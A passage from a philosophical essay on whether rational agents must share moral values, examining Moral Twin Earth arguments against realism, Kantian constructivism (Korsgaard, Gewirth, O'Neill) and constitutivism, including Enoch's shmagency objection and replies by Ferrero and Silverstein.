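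The last reply is that asking whether to kill is the same as asking whether one ought to kill, so an answer to the second question settles the first. Clarke-Doane asks what "settles" means here. If it describes a fact, there will be a rival fact about an alternative notion, settling-twin. If it expresses a commitment, then the commitment, not the fact, closes the question, as Clarke-Doane claims. Expressivists avoid the problem because they think that a judgment about what one ought to do is already something like a decision.

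Realists may feel that Clarke-Doane can't defeat every claim just by adding "twin" to a word. But the reply that wondering what to do just is wondering what one *ought* to do has a simpler problem. When Twin Earthlings wonder whether to kill the one, they ask what they ought-twin to do, so the reply implies that they can't be wondering what to do, even though they think hard and then act on their conclusion. It seems more likely that they face the same practical question as we do and use different facts to answer it.

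### Whether there could be rival concepts

Eklund developed a version of this problem in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He imagines a community called the Others, whose concepts guide action just as ours do but apply to different acts. In *Reply to Critics*, he says that some people will be content with the observation that we seek to do what is right and the Others seek to do what is "right" in their sense. His target is the *ardent realist*, who thinks that reality itself favours certain ways of acting.

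An ardent realist thinks there is a real question about whose concepts to use, but Eklund doubts that anyone can state it. If we ask which concepts are right, we use our own concept of rightness, which is one of the concepts in dispute, and the Others can ask the same thing using theirs. If we ask which concepts mark the deepest divisions in reality, or anything else in non-normative terms, we are asking a different question. The ardent realist must therefore either give up the original question or say that it can't be put into words.

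Eklund sees one way out, which is that perhaps all concepts that guide action in a certain way must, because of this role, refer to the same property. The Others would then be talking about rightness too, and if they applied their word to different acts than we do, they or we would be mistaken. But there might be several slightly different roles, each with its own property. The link between role and property could also hold for an irrelevant reason. If a capricious god arranged for every such concept to refer to the same acts, that wouldn't make those acts worth choosing. Tristram McPherson and David Plunkett object similarly that ruling out rival concepts wouldn't explain why the remaining one is important. Eklund agrees that being the only one of its kind doesn't show that something is good. If he makes up a song and nobody else has sung it, his performance of it is trivially the best.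 He still thinks the ardent realist has to rule out rivals, and concludes that if doing so isn't enough, that is a problem for ardent realism.

In *Starry, Starry "Right"* (2025), Sarah McGrath defends realists by arguing that facts can settle practical questions, because facts about what will happen settle what to expect. If I know that it will rain, I have nothing left to decide about whether to expect rain. Clarke-Doane replies in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2025) that "it will rain" doesn't entail "I ought to expect rain". He adds that someone who doubts a rule of logic can still wonder whether to draw the conclusion of a valid argument that uses it.

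McGrath's example is more convincing than this reply suggests, since it's hard to imagine someone who knows that it will rain and still wonders whether to expect it. But that may be because knowing that it will rain requires believing it, and believing it already amounts to expecting rain. Knowing that I ought to kill someone doesn't amount to intending to do it. So the example shows that some knowledge leaves nothing to settle, but not that knowledge of value does.

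She also suggests that normative properties might have no rivals, just as some philosophers think no property could closely resemble consciousness but differ slightly from it. She offers realists a more modest picture, in which deliberation starts from ordinary facts, such as that a child is drowning, and ends in a decision. Moral theories then explain why certain things are the things to do, much as linguists describe the rules of a language without telling anyone how to talk. Clarke-Doane objects that moral theory would then be no more practical than psychology. McGrath may not mind this, but realists like Enoch would, since Enoch's main argument was that we need normative truths to deliberate.

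### Knowing everything and acting differently

Suppose both communities now know every fact about ought and ought-twin, and their members are consistent and good at achieving their ends. When the case arises, Earthlings kill the one and Twin Earthlings let the five die. Neither group has a false belief that would explain the difference.

Earthlings can truly say that the Twin Earthlings act wrongly and, in the substantive sense, irrationally, and the Twin Earthlings can truly say that Earthlings act wrongly-twin and irrationally-twin. In Scanlon's narrower sense, people are irrational when their attitudes conflict with their own judgments about reasons. This sense doesn't clearly favour either side. The Twin Earthlings know that what Earthlings call "reasons" favour killing the one. If that knowledge counts as a judgment about reasons, they are irrational. But if a judgment about reasons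 has to be the kind that a person uses to decide what to do, their attitudes fit their judgments, so they are not irrational in this sense.

Caligula could be in the same position. He might know that his victims' pain is a decisive reason to stop and a decisive reason-twin to continue, and consistently follow reasons-twin. He wouldn't be ignorant, and he wouldn't be weak-willed either, because he does what he has concluded he will do. A realist can still insist that he ought to stop, and Caligula would agree.

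This conclusion depends on there being rival facts for Caligula to follow. If an ardent realist could show that every concept with the right role refers to the same property, then the judgments that guide Caligula would be ordinary factual mistakes. Nobody has yet shown this in a way that also explains why that property matters. Until someone does, realists can't infer from the existence of value facts that rational agents who knew them all would act alike.

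## Deriving shared values from practical reason

Kantian constructivists try to derive shared values from the agent's own reasoning rather than from independent facts about value. If they are right, Caligula is making a mistake by standards he can't reject, because he relies on them whenever he decides to do anything.

### Rawls on justice

In *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980), three lectures he gave at Columbia University, Rawls worried about political disagreement among citizens of a democracy, who have different religions and ideals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought discussion reaches a stalemate if each side claims to see the moral truth and accuses the other of blindness. He proposed that citizens look instead for principles they could agree on.

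Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own class, talents, religion or aims. Someone who doesn't know whether she is a Catholic or an atheist has good reason to reject a state church. He held that whatever principles people would choose under these conditions are just, and that there are no prior facts about justice for them to discover.

Rawls did not mean this procedure to persuade everyone. It represents citizens as free and equal, and he thought the members of a democratic society already see themselves that way. A man who thinks he was born to rule has no obvious reason to care what people would choose if they did not know the position they were born into. *Starting Points* distinguishes constructions that have authority only for "reasonable people" already interested in justice from constructions whose authority is unrestricted.

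### Correct answers without prior facts

Christine Korsgaard wanted the unrestricted kind. In her 1992 Cambridge lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, she accepts procedural realism, the view that there are right and wrong ways to answer moral questions. She rejects *substantive realism*, which holds that these ways are right because they track independent facts. Procedural realism alone commits her to very little. Even someone who answers "How should I live?" with "just as you like" is a procedural realist, since he thinks people who live by duty against their inclinations are making a mistake.

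Korsgaard illustrates the difference with means and ends. If a man is determined to catch the 8.15 train, he has a reason to leave the house in time. Hardly anyone thinks that special entities must exist to explain this reason. Following Kant, Korsgaard explains it by what it is to will an end. Willing something, unlike merely wishing for it, means setting yourself to bring it about, and so taking the available means. She hopes to show that moral reasons also come from the nature of the will.

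Korsgaard objects that substantive realism does not help someone who doubts whether morality really binds her. Suppose morality requires a woman to die rather than betray her friends, and she asks whether she truly must. The realist can review the reasons why betrayal is wrong, but after that he can only assure her that it is true. Korsgaard compares him to a philosopher who argues that something must exist necessarily, because otherwise nothing would explain why anything exists, and then announces that this something is God. In her view, both see that a chain of questions must end somewhere, and both place the end where they wanted to find it.

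Realists can fairly answer that every justification stops somewhere, so Korsgaard needs a less arbitrary stopping place than theirs. She looks for it in the person asking for the justification.

### From reflection to humanity

Her argument has five main steps:

1. A reflective agent can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it. Once she has asked, the desire alone no longer settles the matter, so she needs a reason.
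2. She finds reasons in her *practical identities*, the descriptions under which she values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being someone's friend or a member of a church.
3. She could give up most of these identities. But she couldn't give up all of them, because she would then have no reasons and couldn't act.
4. Her need for some identity or other comes from being a reflective creature, which Korsgaard calls her humanity. If she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must also treat her humanity as one. So if she values anything, she must value her own humanity.
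5. Reasons are public, in the sense that people can share them and give them to each other. So she must value humanity in other people too.

The first two steps give the agent only a requirement to act on some law. Korsgaard thinks that acting for a reason means acting on a principle one could will as a law. She calls this requirement the *categorical imperative* and argues that it binds every free will, because it requires only that the will have some law of its own. But it doesn't determine what the law must cover. An agent whose law covers only the desire of the moment will follow every whim, and one whose law covers her whole life will be an egoist. Korsgaard uses the term *moral law* only for a law that covers all rational beings, so the last two steps have to rule out the narrower options.

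Suppose a nurse at the end of a night shift wants to skip her last round and asks herself whether being tired is a good enough reason. She decides it isn't, because a nurse doesn't leave patients unchecked. But she might then ask why she should be a nurse at all. She could answer that she is a mother and needs the wages, or that her church taught her to care for the sick, and then question those roles in turn. Eventually she sees that she could give up any one of these roles but not all of them. If she then asks whether it matters that creatures like her live by their roles, Korsgaard thinks she has "no option but to say yes". If she said no, she would have no reason to do anything.

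So far she has committed herself only to her own humanity. Suppose she handles a patient roughly and he asks how she would like it if someone did that to her. She realises that she would resent it as well as dislike it, and would think the other person was obliged to stop. That obligation would come from her objection, which she would make simply as a person. The patient is a person too, so his objection obliges her to stop.

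### Cohen's Mafioso

The Mafioso example comes from G. A. Cohen, who raised it as an objection to Korsgaard's argument in a commentary published with her lectures in 1996. The Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour. He doesn't believe he should relieve suffering just because it is suffering, or keep a promise just because it is a promise. When the code demands something hideous and he is tempted to run away, he steels himself, because if he ran, he would no longer be the man he values being. The early steps of Korsgaard's argument therefore seem to imply that he is obliged to kill an informer in exactly the way the nurse is obliged to check her patients.

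Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso's obligation is real, because a law he has made for himself binds him until he makes another. But she also thinks he has a deeper obligation to stop being a Mafioso, which he would discover if he asked why strength and honour matter. He might answer that a man is nothing without a family to be loyal to. Communitarian critics of liberalism make a similar claim, that our lives are meaningless without particular ties. Korsgaard points out in her lectures that this is a plea on behalf of all human beings, so anyone who makes it has stopped thinking only as a member of his own group. The Mafioso's claim about needing a family is equally true of the informer.

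A Mafioso who never asks these questions will not reach that conclusion. Korsgaard answered that reflection has its own rule, to keep going until no further question remains. *Deep Reflection* defends her, arguing that Cohen overlooks how much immoral action comes from inadequate reflection. It draws on one of her early papers about practical reason to address Cohen's case. It also rejects J. David Velleman's reading of her view as concessive, arguing that he has confused her account of agency with his own.

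This defence depends on the last two steps. If more reflection would lead the Mafioso to value the informer's humanity, he has stopped too soon. If it wouldn't, he may have thought about his code for years and found nothing wrong with it, and calling his reflection inadequate would just be a way of disagreeing with him.

Even if the argument succeeds, it may not stop the Mafioso from shooting. Korsgaard writes that the laws of morality don't abolish an agent's narrower laws and needn't always override them, and she gives no account of how to resolve conflicts between the two. The Mafioso could therefore have two genuine obligations and no settled way to choose between them.

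Cohen also doubted that obligations always involve a threat to one's identity. As Downing summarises him, a man can do things that he regards as wrong but that are quite typical of him. Korsgaard accepts that an identity can survive a few lapses, and that people take advantage of this. If so, some obligations must bind us even when we could break them without losing our sense of who we are.

### Whether the source of value must be valuable

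The fourth step moves from the claim that humanity makes valuing possible to the claim that we must value humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many critics reject this move, because what a thing's value depends on need not be valuable itself. For example, a jury's verdict can make a man legally guilty without the jury being guilty.

In *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021), Korsgaard says she no longer needs the general principle that these critics attack. She now starts from the idea that valuing a person normally means treating the things that person cares about as worth something. If I value a friend who paints, I will treat the success of her exhibition as worth something. Now suppose a man takes his wish to learn the cello as reason enough to buy one. He is treating himself as he would treat a friend he valued, so he does value himself, even if he says otherwise.

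The reply works well for cellos, but less well for the nurse. She checks her patients because they might be getting worse, not because checking them interests her. She could despise herself and still think the patients mattered. Korsgaard would say that nothing matters to her except through some conception of herself that she endorses. A realist would say that she endorses being a nurse because patients matter, and the example alone doesn't show who is right. Caligula is an even harder case for the reply. He would give up his life if that increased the total suffering, so he seems to treat himself as a tool for producing it.

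Korsgaard's new account of valuing a person also leads her to argue, against Kant, that we must value all sentient animals as ends in themselves. Much of what is good for us, such as food and freedom from pain, is good for us because we are animals, not because we can reason. If we treat these goods as worth pursuing because they are good for us, it seems arbitrary to ignore the same goods in the life of a dog. Her view would protect the weak creatures whom Hume imagined and whom Gauthier's bargains leave out.

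A related charge is that Korsgaard assumes realism about the value of humanity. In her lectures, she moves from the claim that we must value human beings to the claim that human beings *are* valuable. The first claim doesn't seem to establish the second. People can't reason for long without trusting their memories, but this doesn't make their memories reliable. Critics think she can connect the two claims only by assuming that humanity has value whether or not anyone values it. There is a similar dispute about Kant. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he wrote that we are immediately conscious of the moral law as a "fact of reason", which some interpreters take as a realist foundation. Korsgaard thinks the best account of his view combines elements of the arguments in that book and the earlier *Groundwork*.

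Korsgaard answers the charge by explaining value in terms of valuing. Humanity is valuable, on her view, because valuers are committed to valuing it, and no further fact is necessary. She admits that in 1986 she was inclined to read Kant's argument as showing that humanity had something like intrinsic value, and that she later changed her mind. Her answer removes the realist premise, but her argument then depends on the commitment being universal. If Caligula lacked it, she couldn't appeal to an independent fact that his victims matter.

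### Asking for reasons from nowhere

In *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), Street also thinks the fourth step fails because of the question Korsgaard wants the nurse to ask. The nurse is supposed to stand back from all her practical identities at once and ask whether she must have any. Street objects that once the nurse has set aside everything she values, nothing is left that could make one answer better than another. The question is like asking whether noon is early without saying what it might be early for. Street has no objection if the nurse asks as a mother whether to go on nursing, or as a nurse whether she is being a good mother, since in each case she still has values by which to judge the answer.

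Korsgaard says that the nurse *must* take something to be a reason. Street finds two possible meanings in this "must". It might describe what it takes to count as an agent, just as a person must have a child to count as a parent. But a childless man isn't failing to do something he has reason to do, and a creature who took nothing to be a reason wouldn't be an agent who had made a mistake. It wouldn't be an agent at all. Alternatively, the "must" might state a genuine reason to value something, but if that reason holds before the nurse values anything, Korsgaard has become a realist. (A separate objection, which David Enoch has pressed, is that someone might not care whether he counts as an agent.)

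Kantians can reply that the nurse never leaves her own standpoint. She already values things when she reflects, and she asks what valuing them commits her to. Korsgaard argued in the published version of her lectures that value is visible only from the inside. She wrote that looking for it from the outside is like cracking open someone's skull to see the colours he sees.

Street can hardly deny that simply valuing something brings commitments, because she thinks anyone who has an end is committed, by their own standards, to taking the necessary means. Some Kantians have tried to build on this. People need certain things, such as being alive, for any purpose, so every agent seems to have a reason to secure them. Such reasons would come from the agent's standpoint without depending on her particular aims.

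This answers Street's claim that the "must" has only two possible meanings by offering a third. But it gives agents a reason to protect their ability to act only as a means to their ends, which falls well short of valuing humanity for its own sake. Caligula, for example, has reason to stay alive and think clearly because that helps him hurt people, and he would lose that reason if his death would cause more suffering than his life.

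### From my humanity to yours

Korsgaard agrees with critics that even if an agent must value his own humanity, consistency doesn't require him to value anyone else's. It only requires him to accept that your humanity gives *you* reasons, just as his gives him reasons. Two people could accept this about each other and remain enemies. She adds that even if consistency did require him to treat you well, he would owe this to himself rather than to you.

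Korsgaard therefore tries to show that reasons were never private. She borrows an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein about a language that only one person could understand. In his example, a man writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation that he can't describe in any other way. He could never misuse the sign, because whatever seemed right to him would be right. But a sign that nobody can misuse has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons are similar. A reason determines what someone should do, so it must be possible for him to disobey it. This requires a lawgiver and a subject, who may be two sides of the same person. She concludes that someone must be able to bind other people to a reason in the same way he binds himself.

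She also appeals to ordinary conversations. A student asks to talk with a teacher, who has a letter to finish and suggests three o'clock tomorrow. The student agrees. Korsgaard thinks the natural description is that they reasoned together and reached a single decision. If reasons were private, each would have consulted his own reasons and announced the result, and the two results would have happened to match.

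The parallel with language shows that other people must be able to understand my reasons, but it's hard to see how it shows more. A chess player can understand why her opponent wants to move his bishop, but this gives her no reason to help him. The student and the teacher could also have reached their agreement as Gauthier's constrained maximisers would, each pursuing his own aims.

Korsgaard anticipates the complaint that she has merely described how susceptible people are to pressure from others. The question "How would you like it?" is supposed to supply the missing obligation, and for most people it probably does. Someone who torments a stranger would usually be outraged to receive the same treatment, and his outrage shows that he thinks a person's objections should count. But a man who believes that the strong may do as they please might accept a beating from someone stronger as fair,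 and Caligula would presumably welcome his own torture if it added to the total amount of suffering. Korsgaard says that the question could have no effect on a person only if he heard the words as mere noise, but Caligula would understand the question and still be unmoved by it.

### Gewirth on freedom and well-being

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth had already tried to derive morality from agency in *Reason and Morality* (1978), without relying on practical identities. He argued from what every agent needs:

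1. I act for purposes that I regard as good enough to pursue.
2. I can't successfully pursue any purposes without some freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore hold that other people ought not to take them from me, which means claiming a right to them.
4. I must claim this right simply because I am an agent who has purposes.
5. So I must accept that every other agent has the same right.

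Gewirth claimed that each agent has to accept, from his own point of view, that rights exist, because an agent who denied this would be denying that he is an agent. Gewirth wasn't trying to prove this from outside the agent's point of view.

Caligula should accept the first two steps, since he can't hurt anyone from a prison cell. But he can reject the third, because he can resist anyone who tries to lock him up without thinking that they ought not to. Bernard Williams argued similarly in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an agent who wants others to leave him alone doesn't have to lay down a rule for them.

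Gewirth's defenders say that someone who regards his freedom as necessary has to oppose interference. That's true, but a goalkeeper opposes every shot without thinking that the other team ought not to shoot. If "ought" in the third step means only that Caligula needs people not to interfere, the conclusion will be that his victims need him not to interfere with them, which he already knows. If it means that other people have a reason to leave him alone even when this doesn't serve their own purposes, the conclusion would restrain him, but the first two steps don't show that he has to make such a strong claim. Like Korsgaard, Gewirth has difficulty getting from what an agent values for himself to what he owes anyone else.

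### Starting with more than one agent

Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, makes the move easier by starting with several agents instead of one. They are limited beings who have to share a world and may not want the same things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that reasoning among them "must exhibit patterns that others could discern". If I tell someone to do something because my grandfather said so, I have given no reason to anyone who doesn't recognise his authority. I can offer a reason to everyone only by relying on principles that everyone could follow.

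O'Neill rejects principles such as deceiving or injuring people because not everyone could act on them. If everyone set out to injure others, some would succeed, and their victims would be less able to act on that principle or any other. She doesn't need to prove that an agent values his own humanity, so the objections to Korsgaard's fourth step don't apply to her argument.

O'Neill's argument applies to Caligula only if he has to offer his victims reasons. She points out that people take others to be agents whenever they bargain with them, threaten them or lie to them, as Caligula will often have to do. But he can threaten a victim, and so treat him as someone who can respond to reasons, without offering him a principle he could share. Caligula might reply that he is only giving orders. O'Neill would then say that his orders have no rational authority over his victims, and he could agree.

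Jack Samuel thinks Kantians made a mistake about agency. In *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* (2023), he says constructivism is attractive because it avoids *normative alienation*, in which an agent's supposed reasons have no connection with her as someone who deliberates. She might be unmoved by them, for example, or unable to find out about them. Korsgaard avoids this by drawing reasons from the agent's own will. But Samuel worries that she creates *social alienation*, in which other people become occasions for an agent to meet demands she makes on herself.

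Samuel gives the example of someone who promises himself to smile at strangers more often. If he is grumpy one morning and doesn't smile, he has broken his promise, but he hasn't wronged the strangers, because he never owed them a smile. If the nurse's obligation to be gentle ultimately comes from what she needs in order to be a unified agent, her patient seems to be in the same position as the strangers. Samuel notes that Korsgaard made this objection to other theories. He doubts that she can escape it herself, though he doesn't claim to have proved that she can't.

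His alternative comes from the German philosophers Fichte and Hegel. In Korsgaard's theory, an agent first has a relation to herself, which she can then extend to others. Samuel suggests that a person is an agent only through recognising actual people as agents and being recognised by them. On his view, the nurse became someone who can act for reasons because others made demands on her and treated her as able to answer, not because she first learned to give herself laws and later discovered other people.

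This explains more naturally how one person can owe something to another, but it doesn't obviously extend to everyone. The Mafioso has become an agent through a lifetime of mutual recognition with his family, yet he hasn't learned from it to recognise outsiders. Samuel accepts that trying to derive definite moral requirements from his conception of agency would run into many of Korsgaard's problems. He thinks it more promising to look at how mutual recognition develops in particular forms of social life.

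A constructivist who takes that route has to allow norms that are neither universal nor simply up to the individual. Kenneth Walden argues for factors of this kind in *Practical Reason Not as Such* (2018). He imagines Igor, who responds to an insult by challenging the speaker to a duel. Igor absorbed his honour culture as a child, and it affects which acts look cowardly to him and which options never occur to him. Walden compares this to grammar. English grammar isn't part of language as such, since other languages have different grammars, but an English speaker can't change it the way he can change his mind about what to say.

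If norms like these help to determine what a person has reason to do, the Mafioso's code is more than a personal preference, and his neighbours may have grown up with it too. People can then share values deeply without every rational agent having to share them. But Kantians wanted a reason for the Mafioso to spare the informer that didn't depend on where he grew up.

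## Whether an agent can refuse the standards of agency

Some philosophers think the Mafioso is committed to certain standards just because he acts, wherever he grew up. *Constitutivism* derives norms from what it is to act or to be an agent. Korsgaard's argument for valuing humanity is one version. Other constitutivists describe action differently, and some require much less of an agent than she does.

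### Activities with built-in aims

Chess is the usual model. Two people who move the pieces legally to make a pretty pattern aren't playing chess, because neither is trying to checkmate the other. Once a player is trying to checkmate her opponent, she has a standard for her moves. If she gives away her queen for nothing, she has played badly. She can't reply that checkmate was never her aim without admitting that she was only pretending to play.

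Constitutivists hope that action works in a similar way:

1. Some activities have a built-in aim, so that nobody engages in them without having that aim.
2. An aim sets a standard of success for whoever has it.
3. So everyone who engages in such an activity answers to its standard, whatever else they want.
4. Action has a built-in aim.
5. So every agent answers to the standard which that aim sets.

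Belief is a closer parallel to action than chess, since people can't easily give it up. Many philosophers think belief aims at truth. If a man believes his train is late and it is on time, he is mistaken, even if he has no interest in trains, but he makes no mistake if he only imagines that it is late or supposes it for the sake of argument. And if he sees the train arrive on time, he doesn't need a further reason to stop believing it is late.

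The parallel also suggests where justification might end. Ferrero (2009) points out in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that we can ask whether a rule of inference is good, meaning whether it leads to truth. But we can't use theoretical reasoning to check whether truth is the correct standard for theoretical reasoning, because truth determines what "correct" means there, just as the rules of chess determine which moves are legal.

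Critics worry that if an event had to meet the standards of action to count as an action, there would be no bad actions. One reply is that someone can aim to meet a standard and fall short, as a beginner at chess can aim at checkmate and play badly. Korsgaard similarly holds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an agent must at least be trying to follow the principles of practical reason, though he may do it badly. But a torturer who isn't trying to respect anybody hasn't failed at something he was attempting. To criticise him this way, constitutivists have to show that his cruelty defeats an aim he already has.

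### Making sense of oneself

J. David Velleman thinks the built-in aim of action is to be intelligible to oneself. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he imagines someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realises that he doesn't know what he is doing there, and stops until he remembers. Velleman takes this to show that we ordinarily do only what we can make sense of. In *How We Get Along* (2009), he compares an agent to an actor who improvises the part of himself, choosing what it would make sense for this character to do next. On this view, a reason for acting is something that would help the agent understand what he was doing.

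The philosopher Phil Clark describes Velleman as explaining first how practical reason can be objective and then how it supports morality. The support is indirect. People understand themselves more easily when others understand them, and shared ways of dealing with each other make this easier. A man who tells every acquaintance a different story about himself, for example, will struggle to keep track of who he is supposed to be. Velleman thinks these pressures favour morality over time without requiring it, so an agent who found a cruel life perfectly intelligible would break no rule of practical reason.

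He also allows agents to understand themselves in different ways. As Ferrero reports, one agent might want his life to make sense as a story, while another wants a psychological explanation of what he does. The nature of agency doesn't determine which of these to prefer, so two agents in the same situation could find different actions intelligible.

### Activity and resistance

Paul Katsafanas takes his account of action from Nietzsche. In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), he argues that action has two built-in aims. One is *agential activity*, which a person achieves when he approves of what he does and would still approve if he knew more about his motives. Suppose a man turns down a promotion and admires his own modesty. If he would stop approving of his choice once he learned that he made it out of fear of failing, he wasn't fully active.

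The other aim is what Nietzsche called *will to power*, which Katsafanas understands as seeking out resistance and overcoming it. He argues that human actions come from drives, and that drives push us towards activities more than results. A climber who wanted only to be at the summit would take a helicopter if offered one, but most climbers would refuse because they want the difficulty. If all our actions have this aim, we have some reason to look for challenges in whatever we do.

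Katsafanas uses these aims to test values people already have, not to derive a list of duties. For instance, someone who thinks the best life is one without effort holds a value that conflicts with an aim present in everything he does, so he has a reason to revise that value. The second aim depends on having drives of a certain kind. An agent that wanted only results might have no reason to prefer the hard way up a mountain.

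### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith tries to derive much more. He had earlier hoped that fully rational agents would come to want the same things whatever they wanted at first. In *A Constitutivist Theory of Reasons* (2013) and related papers, he gives an argument for why some of their desires would have to be the same. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some kinds of thing set a standard for their own members, as "toaster" does. "Agent" is such a kind. An agent's function is to know what the world is like and to realise its desires in it.
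2. An ideal agent has these two capacities to the full and can exercise them whatever it happens to desire.
3. The capacities can conflict. A man who longs to believe that his wife is faithful could satisfy this desire by ignoring the evidence. An ideal agent therefore has a stronger desire not to interfere with its own thinking.
4. Thinking and acting take time, so an agent relies on its later self to carry on what it has begun, and the later self relies on it to leave the capacities intact. An ideal agent therefore wants to help its later self to have these capacities, and not to interfere when the later self uses them.
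5. Agents depend on each other in much the same way, and it would be arbitrary to care only about one's own capacities. So an ideal agent wants to help all agents to have them, and not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
6. These desires are *dominant*, meaning that they take priority over any others that conflict with them.
7. What an agent has reason to do depends on what its ideal counterpart would want. So every agent has reasons to help others and not to interfere with them.

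If Smith's argument works, Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people, because torture wrecks his victims' ability to think and to live as they want. The desires to help and not to interfere belong to Caligula's ideal counterpart, and Caligula himself may have neither, so Smith doesn't need to show that Caligula values his own humanity or already cares about anybody.

The third step is doubtful, though. The ideal agent has to be able to think well even if a desire tempts it not to. A desire not to interfere with its thinking would protect that ability, but so would a mind whose desires couldn't affect its beliefs. A man with a mind like that could long for his wife to be faithful and still follow the evidence. He would have both capacities in full without wanting to protect either.

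The fifth step is harder to defend. Like Gewirth, Smith has to get from what an agent needs for himself to concern for other people. He argues that it is arbitrary to care about one's later self and ignore everyone else. But one's later self, unlike most strangers, will finish one's projects. A thin description of an agent's function doesn't settle whether this difference justifies the exception, because that is a question about what matters. Michael Bukoski also rejects Smith's derivation in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (2016).

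### The shmagent

David Enoch thinks the whole strategy fails, even if one of these derivations succeeds. *Shmagency revisited* (Enoch 2011) describes constitutivism as a family of attempts to ground normativity in the standards, motives or aims that constitute action and agency. Enoch had already set out his objection in *Agency, shmagency* (Enoch 2006). There he grants that action has a built-in aim and that certain norms follow from it. He then imagines someone who isn't interested in being an agent and is happy to be a *shmagent*, who is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim, and who performs "shmactions" instead of actions. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that he can't act without trying to unify himself, he asks why he should act.

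*The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) explains the objection with a game of chess in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct chess move, but the player should get up and leave. The standards of chess matter to what she should do only if she has a reason to play, and the rules of chess can't give her one. If agency is similar, constitutivists have shown only that someone who has a reason to be an agent has a reason to do what agency requires. Enoch concludes that the reason to be an agent would have to come from somewhere else, and as a robust realist he suggests that it comes from normative truths that don't depend on us.

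Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. Agency has the largest jurisdiction of any activity, since playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to play are all exercises of agency. It is also closed under reflection, meaning that we are still exercising agency when we consider whether agency is worthwhile, because weighing reasons is part of what agents do. A chess player, by contrast, can stop playing while she considers whether chess is worthwhile.

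People can stop being agents, by falling asleep or by killing themselves. But Ferrero points out that someone deciding whether to die is still looking for a good enough reason, and if she decides to, she still has to choose effective means, so she isn't indifferent to the standards of agency. Something that really was indifferent couldn't challenge anybody, even if it happened to make sounds like the shmagent's speech.

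Enoch suggested that the shmagent might take part in agency under protest, without accepting its aims. A prisoner can go through the motions of chess at gunpoint. Ferrero answers that the prisoner is still a genuine agent, since he moves the pieces in order to stay alive. People can pretend to play chess because pretending is a different activity from playing, but pretending to be an agent would itself be an exercise of agency.

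### Stuck with an aim

Enoch answers that being unable to escape a standard doesn't give it authority. He describes himself as a grudging patriot, who thinks patriotism is unjustified but is still moved by the national anthem and cares how his country's tennis team does. He has tried to stop caring and can't. It still makes sense for him to ask whether he should care, and he is fairly sure he shouldn't. If every agent has some aim they can't get rid of, they can ask the same question about that aim.

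He also objects that Ferrero treats the sceptic as an opponent to be disqualified. A philosopher who argues in a paper that writing papers corrupts the mind may be inconsistent, but if her argument is good, everyone else who writes papers has a problem. The shmagent likewise represents a doubt that agents can have about their own aims, and showing that no shmagent could express the doubt doesn't remove it.

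This seems right as a point about authority, but Ferrero's reply still answers the complaint that constitutivists must give reasons to beings outside agency altogether. He never claimed that it proved more. He accepts that an agent can ask whether she has reason to remain one, and that the nature of agency doesn't guarantee that she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later concluded that the appeal to inescapability works best as a defence and can't support a robust morality.

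Silverstein defends constitutivism without relying on inescapability. He thinks agency is easy to escape. A person may have to act in order to stop being an agent, but she can still stop, just as a man who has to stand up before leaving his office can still leave.

Silverstein then separates two ways of asking why one should be an agent. An agent can ask it about herself, as people do when they consider a general anaesthetic or think of throwing themselves on a grenade to save their friends. These are ordinary practical questions, and the standard built into agency answers them. Sometimes it may tell her to give up agency. If action aimed at pleasure, for example, the standard might advise an agent to stop deliberating for a while, because people who think constantly about pleasure often get less of it. He argues that such advice doesn't undermine the standard, because the standard is what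 gives the advice its authority.

Someone could instead ask whether a being that isn't an agent has a reason to become one. Silverstein thinks this question makes no sense, because only a creature that can reason its way to an action has reasons to act. On his view, a squirrel does many things without having any reason to do them, and the shmagent is in the same position. He becomes an agent again when he wakes up in the morning, but he doesn't wake up for a reason, and he thinks it would be ludicrous to demand one.

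On the view Silverstein defends, a reason for action just *is* something suitably related to the aim built into action. The standard's authority then comes from what reasons are, and nobody needs a further reason to care about reasons. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (2018), Paakkunainen similarly argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. Silverstein notes that Enoch himself allows for this kind of explanation.

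This is a good answer to Enoch's original objection, but it assumes that reasons just are considerations that serve a certain aim. This raises the Moral Twin Earth problem again. Suppose the beings on Moral Twin Earth make plans, weigh considerations and act on their conclusions, but all of this has a different aim built into it. It isn't obvious that learning what we call "reasons" would change what they do.

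Silverstein could say that these beings are impossible, because anything that really weighs considerations and acts on them is an agent and so shares the aim. Without the aim, they wouldn't be doing anything like what we do. He makes this point about the shmagent, which he compares to a game that is "just like" chess except that it has no pieces, no board and different rules. The comparison is much more convincing if the built-in aim is one that nobody could plan or deliberate without than if it is overcoming resistance or helping others.

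This difficulty gives realists little advantage. Clarke-Doane asks whether to act on the independent facts that Enoch defends, and that question is very close to Enoch's own question about agency.

### Thin agents and thick ones

Ferrero distinguishes the general concept of agency from conceptions of it. The concept covers any creature that can guide its conduct by what it sees as reasons, and can ask for and give reasons. Velleman's and Korsgaard's theories are rival conceptions of what this involves. Ferrero argues only that agency in the general sense is inescapable. So if a shmagent does everything the general concept requires but has no interest in unifying himself, he is still an agent, and Korsgaard's conception is wrong.

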